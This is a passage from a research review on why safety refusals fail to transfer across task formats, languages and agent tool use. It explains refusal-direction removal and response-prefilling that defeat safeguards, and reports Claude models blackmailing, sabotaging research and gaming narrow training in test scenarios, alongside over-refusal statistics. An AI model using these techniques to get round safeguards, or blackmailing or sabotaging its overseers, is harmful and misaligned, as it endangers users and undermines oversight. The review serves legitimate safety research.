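Neither project tested refusals in other task formats. The customers' tasks included labelling sentiment and topics, judging grammar and solving mathematics problems, but the harmful prompts were all requests that the model was meant to answer directly, whether plain, disguised or presented as images. None asked it to summarize, translate or label a harmful text. Both projects measured accuracy on the customer's task, but not how often the model refused harmless questions.

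### SafeGrad against mixed-in refusals on harmless data

Nikkumbh and colleagues did measure over-refusal when they compared SafeGrad with mixing refusals into the training data. For the mixing, they added 47 of Tiny Aya's own refusals to the 1,800 harmless instructions, either once each or in five copies. With five copies, the model was trained on about as many refusals as with SafeGrad. The table averages the two training runs they used for this comparison.

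| Tiny Aya Global | Harmful Korean prompts with flagged answers | Harmless English prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| No protection | 17.2% | 6.0% |
| SafeGrad | 8.9% | 9.8% |
| Refusals mixed in once | 8.4% | 14.8% |
| Refusals mixed in five times | 6.2% | 15.0% |

Mixing in each refusal once protected the model about as well as SafeGrad, although the model was trained on only a fifth as many refusals. But mixing raised over-refusal by about five points, while SafeGrad kept it close to its original level. The researchers tuned neither method, so a different proportion of refusals might have given a better balance. The judge's scores may also be biased towards mixing, because mixing teaches explicit refusal phrases that are easy for the judge to detect. No humans checked these answers.

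SafeGrad's low over-refusal did not carry over to a second model. On IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, it raised refusals of harmless English prompts from 9.6% to between 21.6% and 25.2%.

The same team also trained Tiny Aya to write one-sentence news summaries, which raised the Korean rate by 4.5 points. Five copies of the refusals brought the rate 5.6 points below the unprotected model's without making the summaries worse, but again increased over-refusal. SafeGrad's reduction of 2.3 points was too small to distinguish from chance. The harmful prompts were still direct requests, so even this experiment doesn't show whether the model would refuse to summarize a harmful article.

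### Penalizing drift with little safety data

In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared a similar range of methods on behavior other than refusal. They looked for "selective generalization", in which a model gains a skill from its training data without picking up unwanted habits. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and used about 300 examples of good conduct to try to keep the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects. In another, they trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model became better at arithmetic but also began to agree with users who were wrong.

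Mixing in examples of good conduct was not enough to prevent the bad habits. Giving those examples more weight eventually prevented them but sacrificed the skill. A KL penalty on the same examples balanced good conduct and skill better than the more sophisticated methods, including gradient projection. Results for the arithmetic model varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of methods is more reliable for the medical experiment.

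This fits the SafeGrad result with 10 safety examples, where changing the loss lowered the unsafe rate by 27 points. Adding a KL penalty to the task loss gives a weighted sum, so a developer can use one without gradient surgery. However, the choice of prompts for the penalty matters. Vennemeyer and colleagues applied theirs to the customer's task prompts, and it had the highest average harmful compliance of the six losses on mathematics. Azarbal and colleagues applied it to examples of the behavior they wanted to keep, as did Yi and colleagues.

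A penalty on the first token of a response may not be enough to preserve a refusal. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found 32 requests to which a model trained on harmful data would begin with a refusal at least 90% of the time. In 22 cases, it started to refuse but then produced harmful content. Their method combines a KL penalty on the first token with training on the complete refusal, using eight safety prompts. The combination did better than either part alone in all 15 comparisons.

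Limited safety data preserves safe behavior mainly on prompts that resemble it. In the arithmetic experiment, the model stopped agreeing with wrong answers to the type of problem it was trained on only when Azarbal and colleagues included corrections of that same type. Corrections about capital cities did not help with those problems.

They examined this more closely with an artificial task in which a model assigned colours to points according to a trigger word from one of seven categories. Retraining on new colours for one category reduced accuracy on all the others to zero. Adding one trigger word from a second category to the training data preserved accuracy on that word but on little else. Adding five words from the second category also improved accuracy on some categories missing from the data. If task formats behave like these categories, a few varied examples in a second format could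 protect refusals more widely than many copies of one example.

A KL penalty would make it easy to cover more formats, because the original model supplies the target and nobody has to write refusals. A developer could apply it to harmful documents with instructions to summarize, translate or classify them, though none of these experiments tried this. But the penalty also preserves the original model's compliance, so a model that translated most harmful texts before fine-tuning, as GPT-4o mini did, would go on translating them.

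## Studies of model internals: why refusals fire in one format and not another

A model may summarize a harmful document because it failed to detect the harm, or because it detected the harm and complied anyway. The output looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers study activations, the numbers a model computes while turning a prompt into an answer. Each token has its own list of activations, which each layer updates in turn. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

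*Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is mismatched generalization, where a model's abilities extend to more kinds of input than its safety training does, so it can perform a task in a format where it never learned to refuse. The second is competing objectives, where training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. Later work suggests three more explanations for uneven refusals. Refusals may depend too much on the first few words of the answer, the model may not recognize harm inside a long or supplied text, or it may recognize the harm without acting on it.

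### Tasks and concepts in an artificial language

Whether a request is safe depends on both the task and the concept. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, while "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are safe. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial language around this idea. An input consists of two task tokens and 15 to 25 text tokens generated by a small grammar. Each task token stands for a fixed substitution that replaces every symbol with another. If one task turns a into b and the other turns b into d, the correct output for a is d.

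Of the ten tasks used in safety training, eight are safe to perform on mostly safe text and two are safe to perform on mostly unsafe text. The model therefore has to consider the task and the text together. It refuses by writing the same empty symbol in every position.

The model had about three million weights in six layers. It first learned the grammar and 12 task tokens. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning to train copies of the model to refuse unsafe inputs. Unlearning lowers the loss on refusals and raises it on compliant answers.

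To see what safety training had changed, they compared the weights before and after, mainly in the last two layers. If W is a weight matrix before safety training and ΔW is the change, a token with activations a produces

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa.

Safety training barely changed the model's representations of safe inputs, for which ΔWa was close to zero. For unsafe inputs, ΔWa was much larger and pointed mostly in directions that W could not produce by itself. As a result, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters in the later layers. A single direction accounted for about 62% of the variation within the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% within the safe one.

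The researchers also scaled the update ΔW by a factor α, using weights W + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 moved the clusters further apart. Raising it above 1 made the model trained with supervised fine-tuning more resistant to disguised unsafe inputs, while its performance on safe inputs held up. This is stronger evidence than the clusters alone because it shows that the weight change causes the refusals.

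### Tasks missing from the safety data

Jain and colleagues left two of the 12 task tokens out of safety training. The model could already perform the substitution each one stood for, and it had learned to refuse that same substitution when it was represented by one of the other ten tokens. Each test input combined one left-out token with one used in safety training. The table gives the results for the larger of two learning rates.

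| Safety training | Ordinary unsafe input: refused | Ordinary unsafe input: carried out | Unsafe input with a left-out task token: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.8% | 51.6% | 100% |
| DPO | 99.6% | 11.8% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 99.9% | 5.0% | 98.5% |

With the smaller learning rate, the last column ranges from 92.3% to 100%. The two scores for ordinary unsafe inputs add up to more than 100%, so some responses must count toward both, and a high score for carrying out a task doesn't rule out a refusal. The increase from ordinary inputs to inputs with a token left out is more informative, at 84 points for DPO and 94 for unlearning.

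When the model complied with these inputs, their activations resembled those of safe inputs, and ΔW had little effect on them. The researchers examined only inputs that the model failed to refuse, so the results do not show that every unfamiliar task token has this effect.

In two other tests, the DPO model complied with 31.5% of inputs that combined a safe task with an unsafe one, and with 97.2% of inputs whose text mixed safe and unsafe material. Mixing the text thus weakened refusals about as much as an unfamiliar task token did. Chu and colleagues found that harmless filler made several models more likely to translate a harmful text, which may reflect a similar effect.

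The checks on real models support the clustering account better than the missing-task account. Jain and colleagues wrote about 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts, each pairing an operation with an object, and used GPT-4 to expand each set to 500. Safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The pre-trained Llama-2 did not show this separation, and the weight change again pointed mostly in directions that the original weights did not use. But Meta never released a version of Llama-2 with instruction tuning and no safety training, so the weight change includes the effects of both kinds of training. The unsafe prompts also include verbs such as "hijack", "steal" and "poison", which would be rare in safe prompts, so some of the clustering may reflect vocabulary.

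The only check on Llama with an unfamiliar format is a single example, which changes the language of the request but keeps the task the same. Llama-2-70B refused to explain how to design a bomb when asked in English but answered when asked in Kannada, an Indian language.

The results from the artificial language strongly support the idea that refusals fail in formats missing from the safety data, but they probably exaggerate the effect. This is because the language's task tokens are arbitrary symbols, while "summarize" and "explain" have related meanings that a model learns in pre-training. In Jan and colleagues' experiments, refusals in text form did transfer to translation in one Llama model, which then translated only 2% of the harmful texts.

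### The refusal direction

The single dominant direction in the unsafe cluster resembles one found in much larger models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing one direction from a chat model's activations largely stops the model from refusing, and that adding the direction makes it refuse harmless requests.

To compute the direction, researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model. At a given layer and token position, they subtract the average activations of the harmless prompts from those of the harmful ones:

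r = v(harmful) − v(harmless).

They do this at every layer, for the tokens just after the user's instruction, and keep the candidate whose removal reduces refusals most. Dividing r by its length gives r̂. To remove the direction from activations x, they compute

x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂,

and to add it they compute x′ = x + αr, where α sets the strength. Suppose there were only two activations per token, with averages of (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (2, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0). Removing the direction turns (2.5, 4) into (0, 4), so everything except the refusal component stays the same.

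Removal works best when applied at all layers and positions, while addition needs only one layer. The 2024 experiments tested removal on 100 harmful instructions, and the unmodified chat models refused nearly all of them.

An average difference can reflect anything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, including topic and vocabulary. The removal test partly guards against this, because removing a direction that only tracked vocabulary would probably not affect refusals much. But the test cannot show that the direction is the only one that controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal.

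*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as those on safety grounds and those because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper attributes this to core features that all the refusals share, plus others that mainly affect how a refusal sounds.

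### Tasks and refusals in Llama-3.1-8B

Even if refusals share a mechanism, it may not work the same way in every task. Maskey and colleagues compared activations in Llama-3.1-8B for sentiment labelling, translation, rephrasing, decryption and answering questions about a supplied text. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations, to identify the task. The probes were 80% accurate at the first layer and 99% accurate by the sixth.

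This early success is less impressive because each task had a fixed template with words, such as "translate", that identified it. The clusters in the middle layers are more informative. The researchers measured separation on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean tighter and more distinct clusters. Separation between tasks peaked at 0.45 at layer 12, while separation between refused and answered prompts within a task peaked later, at only 0.17. In the middle layers, the activations seem to be organized mainly by task.

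The researchers then distinguished refusals of harmful requests from over-refusals, in which the model refused harmless tasks that involved alarming text. A single direction captured 79.7% of the variation among the tasks' harmful-refusal directions, but only 46.9% of the variation among their over-refusal directions. Over-refused prompts fell within their own task's cluster, close to the prompts that the model answered.

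Removing the general refusal direction reduced over-refusals, but it reduced refusals of harmful requests more. Adjusting the activations separately for each task eliminated the over-refusals while reducing refusals of harmful requests less.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests refused | Harmless tasks on alarming text refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 65% | 55% |
| General direction removed | 20% | 25% |
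| Task-specific adjustment | 30% | 0% |

This result matters for transfer because Fu and colleagues would count some of these over-refusals as correct. Refusals to process alarming text depend more on the task than refusals of direct harmful requests, which look similar across tasks. Training on refused questions could strengthen the general refusal direction but leave some document tasks largely unaffected.

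The evidence for this task dependence is strongest in Llama. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, tasks also formed clear clusters, but a single direction covered over-refusals almost as well as harmful refusals, with gaps of 4.3 and 6.2 points, compared with 32.8 in Llama. A further problem is that the probes for refusal type perfectly distinguished harmful refusals from over-refusals starting at the first layer, probably because the two sets of prompts came from different datasets and used different words.

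Maskey and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that cause refusals. They replaced the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, with its output from a prompt that the model had answered. Replacing the output of the most effective heads turned only 3 of 49 over-refusals into answers. Refusal in these tasks therefore seems to depend on many components, even if one direction accounts for much of their effect.

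### Languages with and without refusals

Comparing languages is useful because researchers can keep both the task and the harmful request the same. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. They computed each refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and tested it on 572 other harmful prompts per language.

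Unmodified Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Removing the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance in the languages where models normally refused. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, usually raising compliance to around 90% or more. The directions were also nearly parallel, so the model seems to use a similar refusal mechanism in all these languages.

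Wang and colleagues attribute the differences in refusal rates to how clearly the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in each language. In Llama, the separation score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. Harmful prompts that the model answered lay between the harmful and harmless clusters. However, the score alone is a poor predictor of refusals. Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, even though the model complied with harmful prompts far more often in Yoruba.

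*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. In English, the model complied with 4.9% of the harmful prompts and had a separation score of 0.356.

| Language | Normal compliance | Compliance after adding the English direction | Compliance in English after removing this language's direction | Separation score |
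|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 93% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 6% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 33% | 0.065 |

The Belarusian direction works almost as well as the English one, while the Bashkir direction has almost no effect on refusals in English. This makes sense, because little can be learned about refusal by comparing harmful and harmless prompts if the model refuses neither. Still, adding the English direction cut compliance in Bashkir and Tajik by about half, so the refusal mechanism is at least partly available in those languages.

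The same problem could arise with task formats. If a model summarizes nearly every harmful document, a direction computed from summarization prompts may be useless, even if one computed from questions could make the model refuse to summarize.

### Competition from the answer format

The clearest comparison of a model's internals across formats uses multiple-choice and open questions. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) took 3,668 questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security. They asked each one with four possible answers and again as an open question, changing the wording slightly where necessary, so the subject matter was almost the same in both formats.

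Llama-3.1-8B often refused the open-ended questions. In multiple-choice form, it almost always chose a letter, even for questions it had refused in most of ten open-ended runs. It chose the correct letter about as often for refused questions as for others, so the refusals did not come from a lack of knowledge.

The researchers estimated which token was most probable at each layer of the model. For open questions, the probability of a refusal opening such as "I" (as in "I can't") grew gradually from about layer 11. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of such an opening stayed near zero, and the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18.

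They then measured how closely activations at layer 11 aligned with the refusal direction. For questions that the model usually refused, the cosine similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03, and a reference set of harmful prompts scored about 0.34.

To test for competition between answering and refusing, Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. On questions that the model usually refused in open form, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of starting with a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off ten random heads from the same layers had little effect. The refusal signal was weaker because of the instruction to answer with a letter, whether that instruction appeared in the system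 prompt or in the user's message.

This is direct evidence that producing an answer in the required format can compete with refusing. But the effect was small. Even after the change, a refusal opening had a probability of only 5%, and the effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B. Competition over the letter also cannot explain why the refusal signal was already weak at layer 11, several layers before the letter appeared, so the format instruction must have affected something earlier as well.

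A model has more room to refuse in a summary or translation than in a single-letter answer, but the training experiments suggest similar competition there. In one Llama model, the effect of training on refusals in text form carried over to translation, except when the harmless training data consisted of translations.

### Refusals in the first few tokens

Changing the opening of an answer can change the rest of it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They call refusal training shallow when it mainly changes the probabilities of such openings.

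The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test instructions. When researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Models learn in pre-training that a refusal usually follows such an apology, so safety training needs to do little more than make the apology likely.

Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. They also used KL divergence to compare the chat and base models' predictions at each position in a harmful answer, and found much larger differences in the first few tokens than later on.

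Shallow refusals would be easy to lose in a format with a fixed opening. A multiple-choice answer starts with a letter and a sentiment label with a word such as "negative", which leaves little room for an apology. A translation usually starts with the first words of the translated text. If ordinary task training has made these openings very likely, the model may never begin a refusal.

Shallow refusals alone don't explain why a model refuses in one format and not another. A model can start any answer with "I cannot", and Llama-2-7B refused most requests to summarize or translate harmful documents. Missing safety data or competition could make such an opening less likely in some formats. Shallow refusals would then make the consequences worse, because the model would be unlikely to stop once it had started the task.

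Qi and colleagues tried to make refusals deeper by training models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This often made the models more resistant to attacks that change the opening of an answer. The same method applied to documents would train a model to stop partway through a harmful summary.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model could also fail to refuse because it doesn't recognize the harm in the text. The effects of length and harmless filler on released models give this some support, as does the weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts in some languages.

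Still, length and dilution can't be the main reason in every case. The models that Jan and colleagues tested often translated even single hateful sentences, which contain little to distract from the harm.

Recognizing harm and refusing also seem to be partly separate inside a model. *Minionese* summarizes experiments in which Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens just after it. Changing each direction had a different effect. Some disguised requests suppressed the refusal while the harmfulness signal remained, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still carry it out.

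The low cosine with the refusal direction for multiple-choice questions shows that the refusal signal was weak, but the model may still have detected the harm. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, since they measured refusal at a stage after the model has to identify the harm.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Bridges Safety?* that harmful requests in less common languages often fail to reach the parts of the model that produce refusals. They identified groups of connected neurons, spread over several layers, that mattered more for refusals than for ordinary answers, and replaced these neurons' activations with their averages on harmless prompts. In languages other than English, this raised Qwen3-8B's rate of complying with harmful requests from 32.5% to 82.7%, while replacing the same number of random connections left it at 32.7%.

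Some of the connections were important both in English and in another language. Replacing only these shared connections raised the rate to 91.7%, more than replacing the whole group did. This is strange, and the method may not isolate the connections very cleanly. Still, both results support the idea that refusals in different languages rely on shared parts.

Miao and colleagues take a model's correct answer to an ordinary question in the same language as evidence that it understood the harmful request. A correct answer rules out complete ignorance of the language, but a model can understand a text's subject without recognizing that the text is harmful. Measuring the harmfulness direction in each language would be a better test.

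The main evidence that models recognize harm in document tasks without acting on it comes from Chu and colleagues, whose models translated far fewer hateful texts when told to check first whether the texts were safe. But the instruction may have created a signal of harm that is missing during ordinary translation.

### How a shared direction can give uneven refusals

A shared refusal direction can be compatible with refusal rates that differ widely between formats if different prompts activate the direction to different degrees. Suppose that a model refuses when r̂·x, the component of its activation x along the refusal direction, is above 4. A harmful text might give a value of 6 when posed as a question, 5 in a translation request and 2 in a summary request. The model would refuse the first two requests but write the summary. Removing r̂ would set all three values to zero and stop the refusals,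 while adding 3 to each value would make the model refuse all three requests.

The experiments that remove or add the direction therefore show that formats or languages share the mechanism that triggers refusal, but not that the same harmful content activates it equally. For example, the same questions produced a signal about a third as strong in multiple-choice format. Similarly, Qwen2.5-14B refused less often in Belarusian than in English, although the directions for the two languages were interchangeable.

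A real model probably has no single threshold. An answer format that competes with refusal could raise the signal needed to trigger one, so even equal signals would produce unequal refusal rates. The task-specific over-refusals in Llama suggest that some refusals also depend on directions that other tasks do not share.

The mechanism depends on the training method too. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added reasoning that explained why each request was safe or harmful, and ORPO. The table shows unsafe answers to 420 harmful prompts, both direct and disguised, and refusals of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

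| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: unsafe / over-refused | Gemma-2-9B: unsafe / over-refused | Qwen3-8B: unsafe / over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama, the component with the largest effect was an attention head after supervised fine-tuning and a feed-forward layer after training with reasoning. In Qwen, feed-forward layers had the largest effects after every method.

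After training with reasoning, Gemma gave few unsafe answers and showed almost no over-refusal, which suggests that explanations can help a model learn a narrower rule. In Llama, however, over-refusal remained at 42.8%. Nguyen and colleagues had to use a different set of prompts for ORPO, so some of its advantage may come from the data. They did not test summaries or translations, and it is unknown whether any of these methods makes refusals transfer better between formats.

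### An experiment to separate the explanations

Some of the five explanations can be true together. Missing safety data and competition concern what happened in training, while the other three concern where a refusal fails inside the finished model. For example, a model might detect harm in a document but fail to refuse because its safety data contained no documents. An experiment to test both kinds of explanation would have to vary the training and measure the activations.

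A researcher could teach four copies of one base model to refuse harmful questions. Two copies would also learn to summarize harmless documents. One copy with that extra training and one without it would learn to refuse to summarize harmful documents. Every copy would also need other instruction data so that it could write a usable summary. If the copy trained only on questions refuses to summarize harmful documents, but the copy that also learned harmless summaries complies, competition is the better explanation. If both comply and only the copies trained to refuse harmful summaries decline, the missing format explains the compliance.

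Researchers could train a fifth copy on the deeper refusals of Qi and colleagues, again using only questions. If it declined many more requests for harmful summaries than an otherwise identical copy trained on ordinary refusals, the dependence on opening words would be an important part of why refusals fail to transfer from questions to summaries.

The researcher would then give each copy the same harmful material as a question and as a document to summarize, and measure the harmfulness and refusal directions separately:

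| Harmfulness signal in the summary task | Refusal signal in the summary task | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | The model does not recognize the harm |
| Strong | Weak | The model recognizes the harm, but this does not trigger a refusal |
| Strong | Strong, but the model complies | The answer format or the opening words override the refusal |

A measured signal could be a side effect rather than a cause of refusal, so the researcher should also change the signal and check whether refusals change. If refusals are missing because the harmfulness signal is weak, raising it to the level found for questions should bring them back. Adding the refusal direction would be a much poorer test, because it makes models refuse harmless requests too.

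The researcher also has to repeat these steps on harmless documents of similar length and vocabulary, to check that the added signal does not just make the model refuse more in general. A direction computed from questions might miss harm that the model represents differently in documents. To test this, the researcher could compute a second direction from some of the matched documents and try it on the rest.

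## From chat to agent tasks: developers' experiments on large models

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as programs that search the web, send email or change a record, often over many steps. Refusing an agent task means withholding an action as well as an answer. The main argument for translating a harmful text is that the user already has it, but that argument does not apply to ordering a forged passport. So it is usually clearer which agent requests a model should refuse than which requests for summaries.

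### The same requests with and without tools

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious agent tasks that require several calls to simulated tools, along with chat requests on similar subjects that need no tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests but only 50.0% of the agent tasks. The three Claude models in the comparison had gaps of about 7 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, refused 95.5% of the chat requests and 88.6% of the agent tasks. The comparison covered at most 76 tasks, so 7 points is about five tasks, and the two sets of prompts were not identical.

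*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) removed the second problem by varying only the instructions and tools around the AgentHarm requests. The table shows how often eight open models refused.

| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in text | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
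| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Telling a model to act as an agent had little effect on refusals by itself. Refusals fell in all eight models once the prompt included descriptions of the tools, even though the requested reply was still text. Instructions to use the tools reduced refusals further. The larger Qwen and Gemma models lost more refusals than the smaller ones, so larger models were not consistently safer.

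Some of the gap may come from the scoring. A judge model rated the chat answers, while a program checked for calls to the tools each task required. An agent that made a harmless first search but would have refused the next step might therefore have been counted as complying.

The models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present, but Rodríguez and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal had to be stronger before the models refused. The requests were worded the same way in both formats. This supports the explanation that a model can recognize harm without refusing.

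*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports an even larger gap, with refusals falling from 58% in chat to 3% in an agent setting for the same model and requests.

### Does a chat refusal predict a safe action?

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and a version with tools. They used twenty fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected patient data or skipped a required approval. The last column below is calculated from their published rates.

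| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Unsafe call after not refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14% |

All five models made unsafe calls less often on requests they had refused in chat, so a chat refusal helps predict the action, though very little for Qwen. This comparison is less strict than the one with unchanged AgentHarm requests, because only the tool versions named specific tools.

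Command R has the lowest rate of unsafe calls, but it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Its score therefore reflects how rarely it uses tools more than how well it chooses actions.

Safety reminders in the system prompt helped some models a lot. Compared with a neutral prompt, they cut unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 25% to 3% for Gemma. Qwen's rate fell from 63% to 39%, and Mistral's hardly changed.

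Gupta and colleagues also restored the activation along the refusal direction to its level in chat. This prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling tools at all. A weaker refusal signal evidently partly causes the unsafe calls, though restoring it does not make a model use tools safely.

Long tasks may weaken refusals further. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text on requests they had refused without tools. The models failed to refuse more often as the number of tool calls increased. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced these failures. The effect of many tool calls resembles that of harmless filler on translation in the tests by Chu and colleagues, since tool results can also bury the harmful part of a prompt.

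### Why chat training was not enough for Claude 4

In a related set of experiments, Anthropic tested whether its own models, acting as agents, would do something harmful that nobody asked for. In fictional scenarios, the model can pursue a goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases.

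Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to a gap in safety training. Most of Claude 4's alignment data was ordinary chats without tools. They argue that when a situation falls outside this training, the model falls back on what it learned in pre-training, including science fiction in which AI systems behave badly.

Two results support this. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of its alignment training on a smaller model, harmful behavior in the agent tests fell only slightly and soon leveled off. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its safety training may have been tied to the name Claude.

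Jain and colleagues found that missing formats had a similar effect in small artificial-language models. But refusing a user's request differs from resisting an opportunity to misbehave, and training could improve one without improving the other.

### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model did not misbehave, taken from thousands of generated scenarios that resembled the tests. This reduced the average rate of misbehavior in the three tests only from 22% to 15%.

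They then added instructions to the system prompt, such as to consider ethics, be open and respect established rules, and generated new responses. They removed these instructions before training the model on the responses, which discussed its values and reasons more fully. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of data | Misbehavior in the tests |
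|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, good conduct only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with fuller reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

The improvement on cases like the test did not carry over to Kutasov and colleagues' separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same problem. Its training included cases like the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on such cases.

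Training on the test can therefore leave a developer worse off, because the test no longer detects a problem that still exists elsewhere. Jan and colleagues' fine-tuned models posed a similar risk because they still refused to write harmful text.

### Advice, documents and stories

The advice data looks much less like the test. It consists of chats in which a user faces a dilemma and the model helps them think it through. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far automated defenses should be able to act without human approval. The user makes the decision, and the model takes no action.

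In the agent tests, 3 million tokens of this training worked about as well as 85 million tokens of training on cases like those in the tests. It also carried over to the separate audit, where the advice-trained model had the best overall score for misaligned behavior of the models compared. The audit was an older version, but it is better evidence of transfer than the blackmail tests because the researchers had not designed the training around it.

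The quality of the answers mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude compared each response with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%. Discussing ethical dilemmas in chat had little effect by itself.

The researchers also trained base models on synthetic documents about the constitution, written to look like blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts, and then gave the models ordinary chat training. A collection of more than 300 million tokens, including some fiction, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A collection with more emphasis on stories about admirable AI systems reduced it from 65% to 19%.

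Many of these stories describe ordinary difficult conversations and have nothing to do with blackmail. They give the character's reasons as well as its actions. In one set of experiments, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know which features of the stories matter, and suggest that any set of stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

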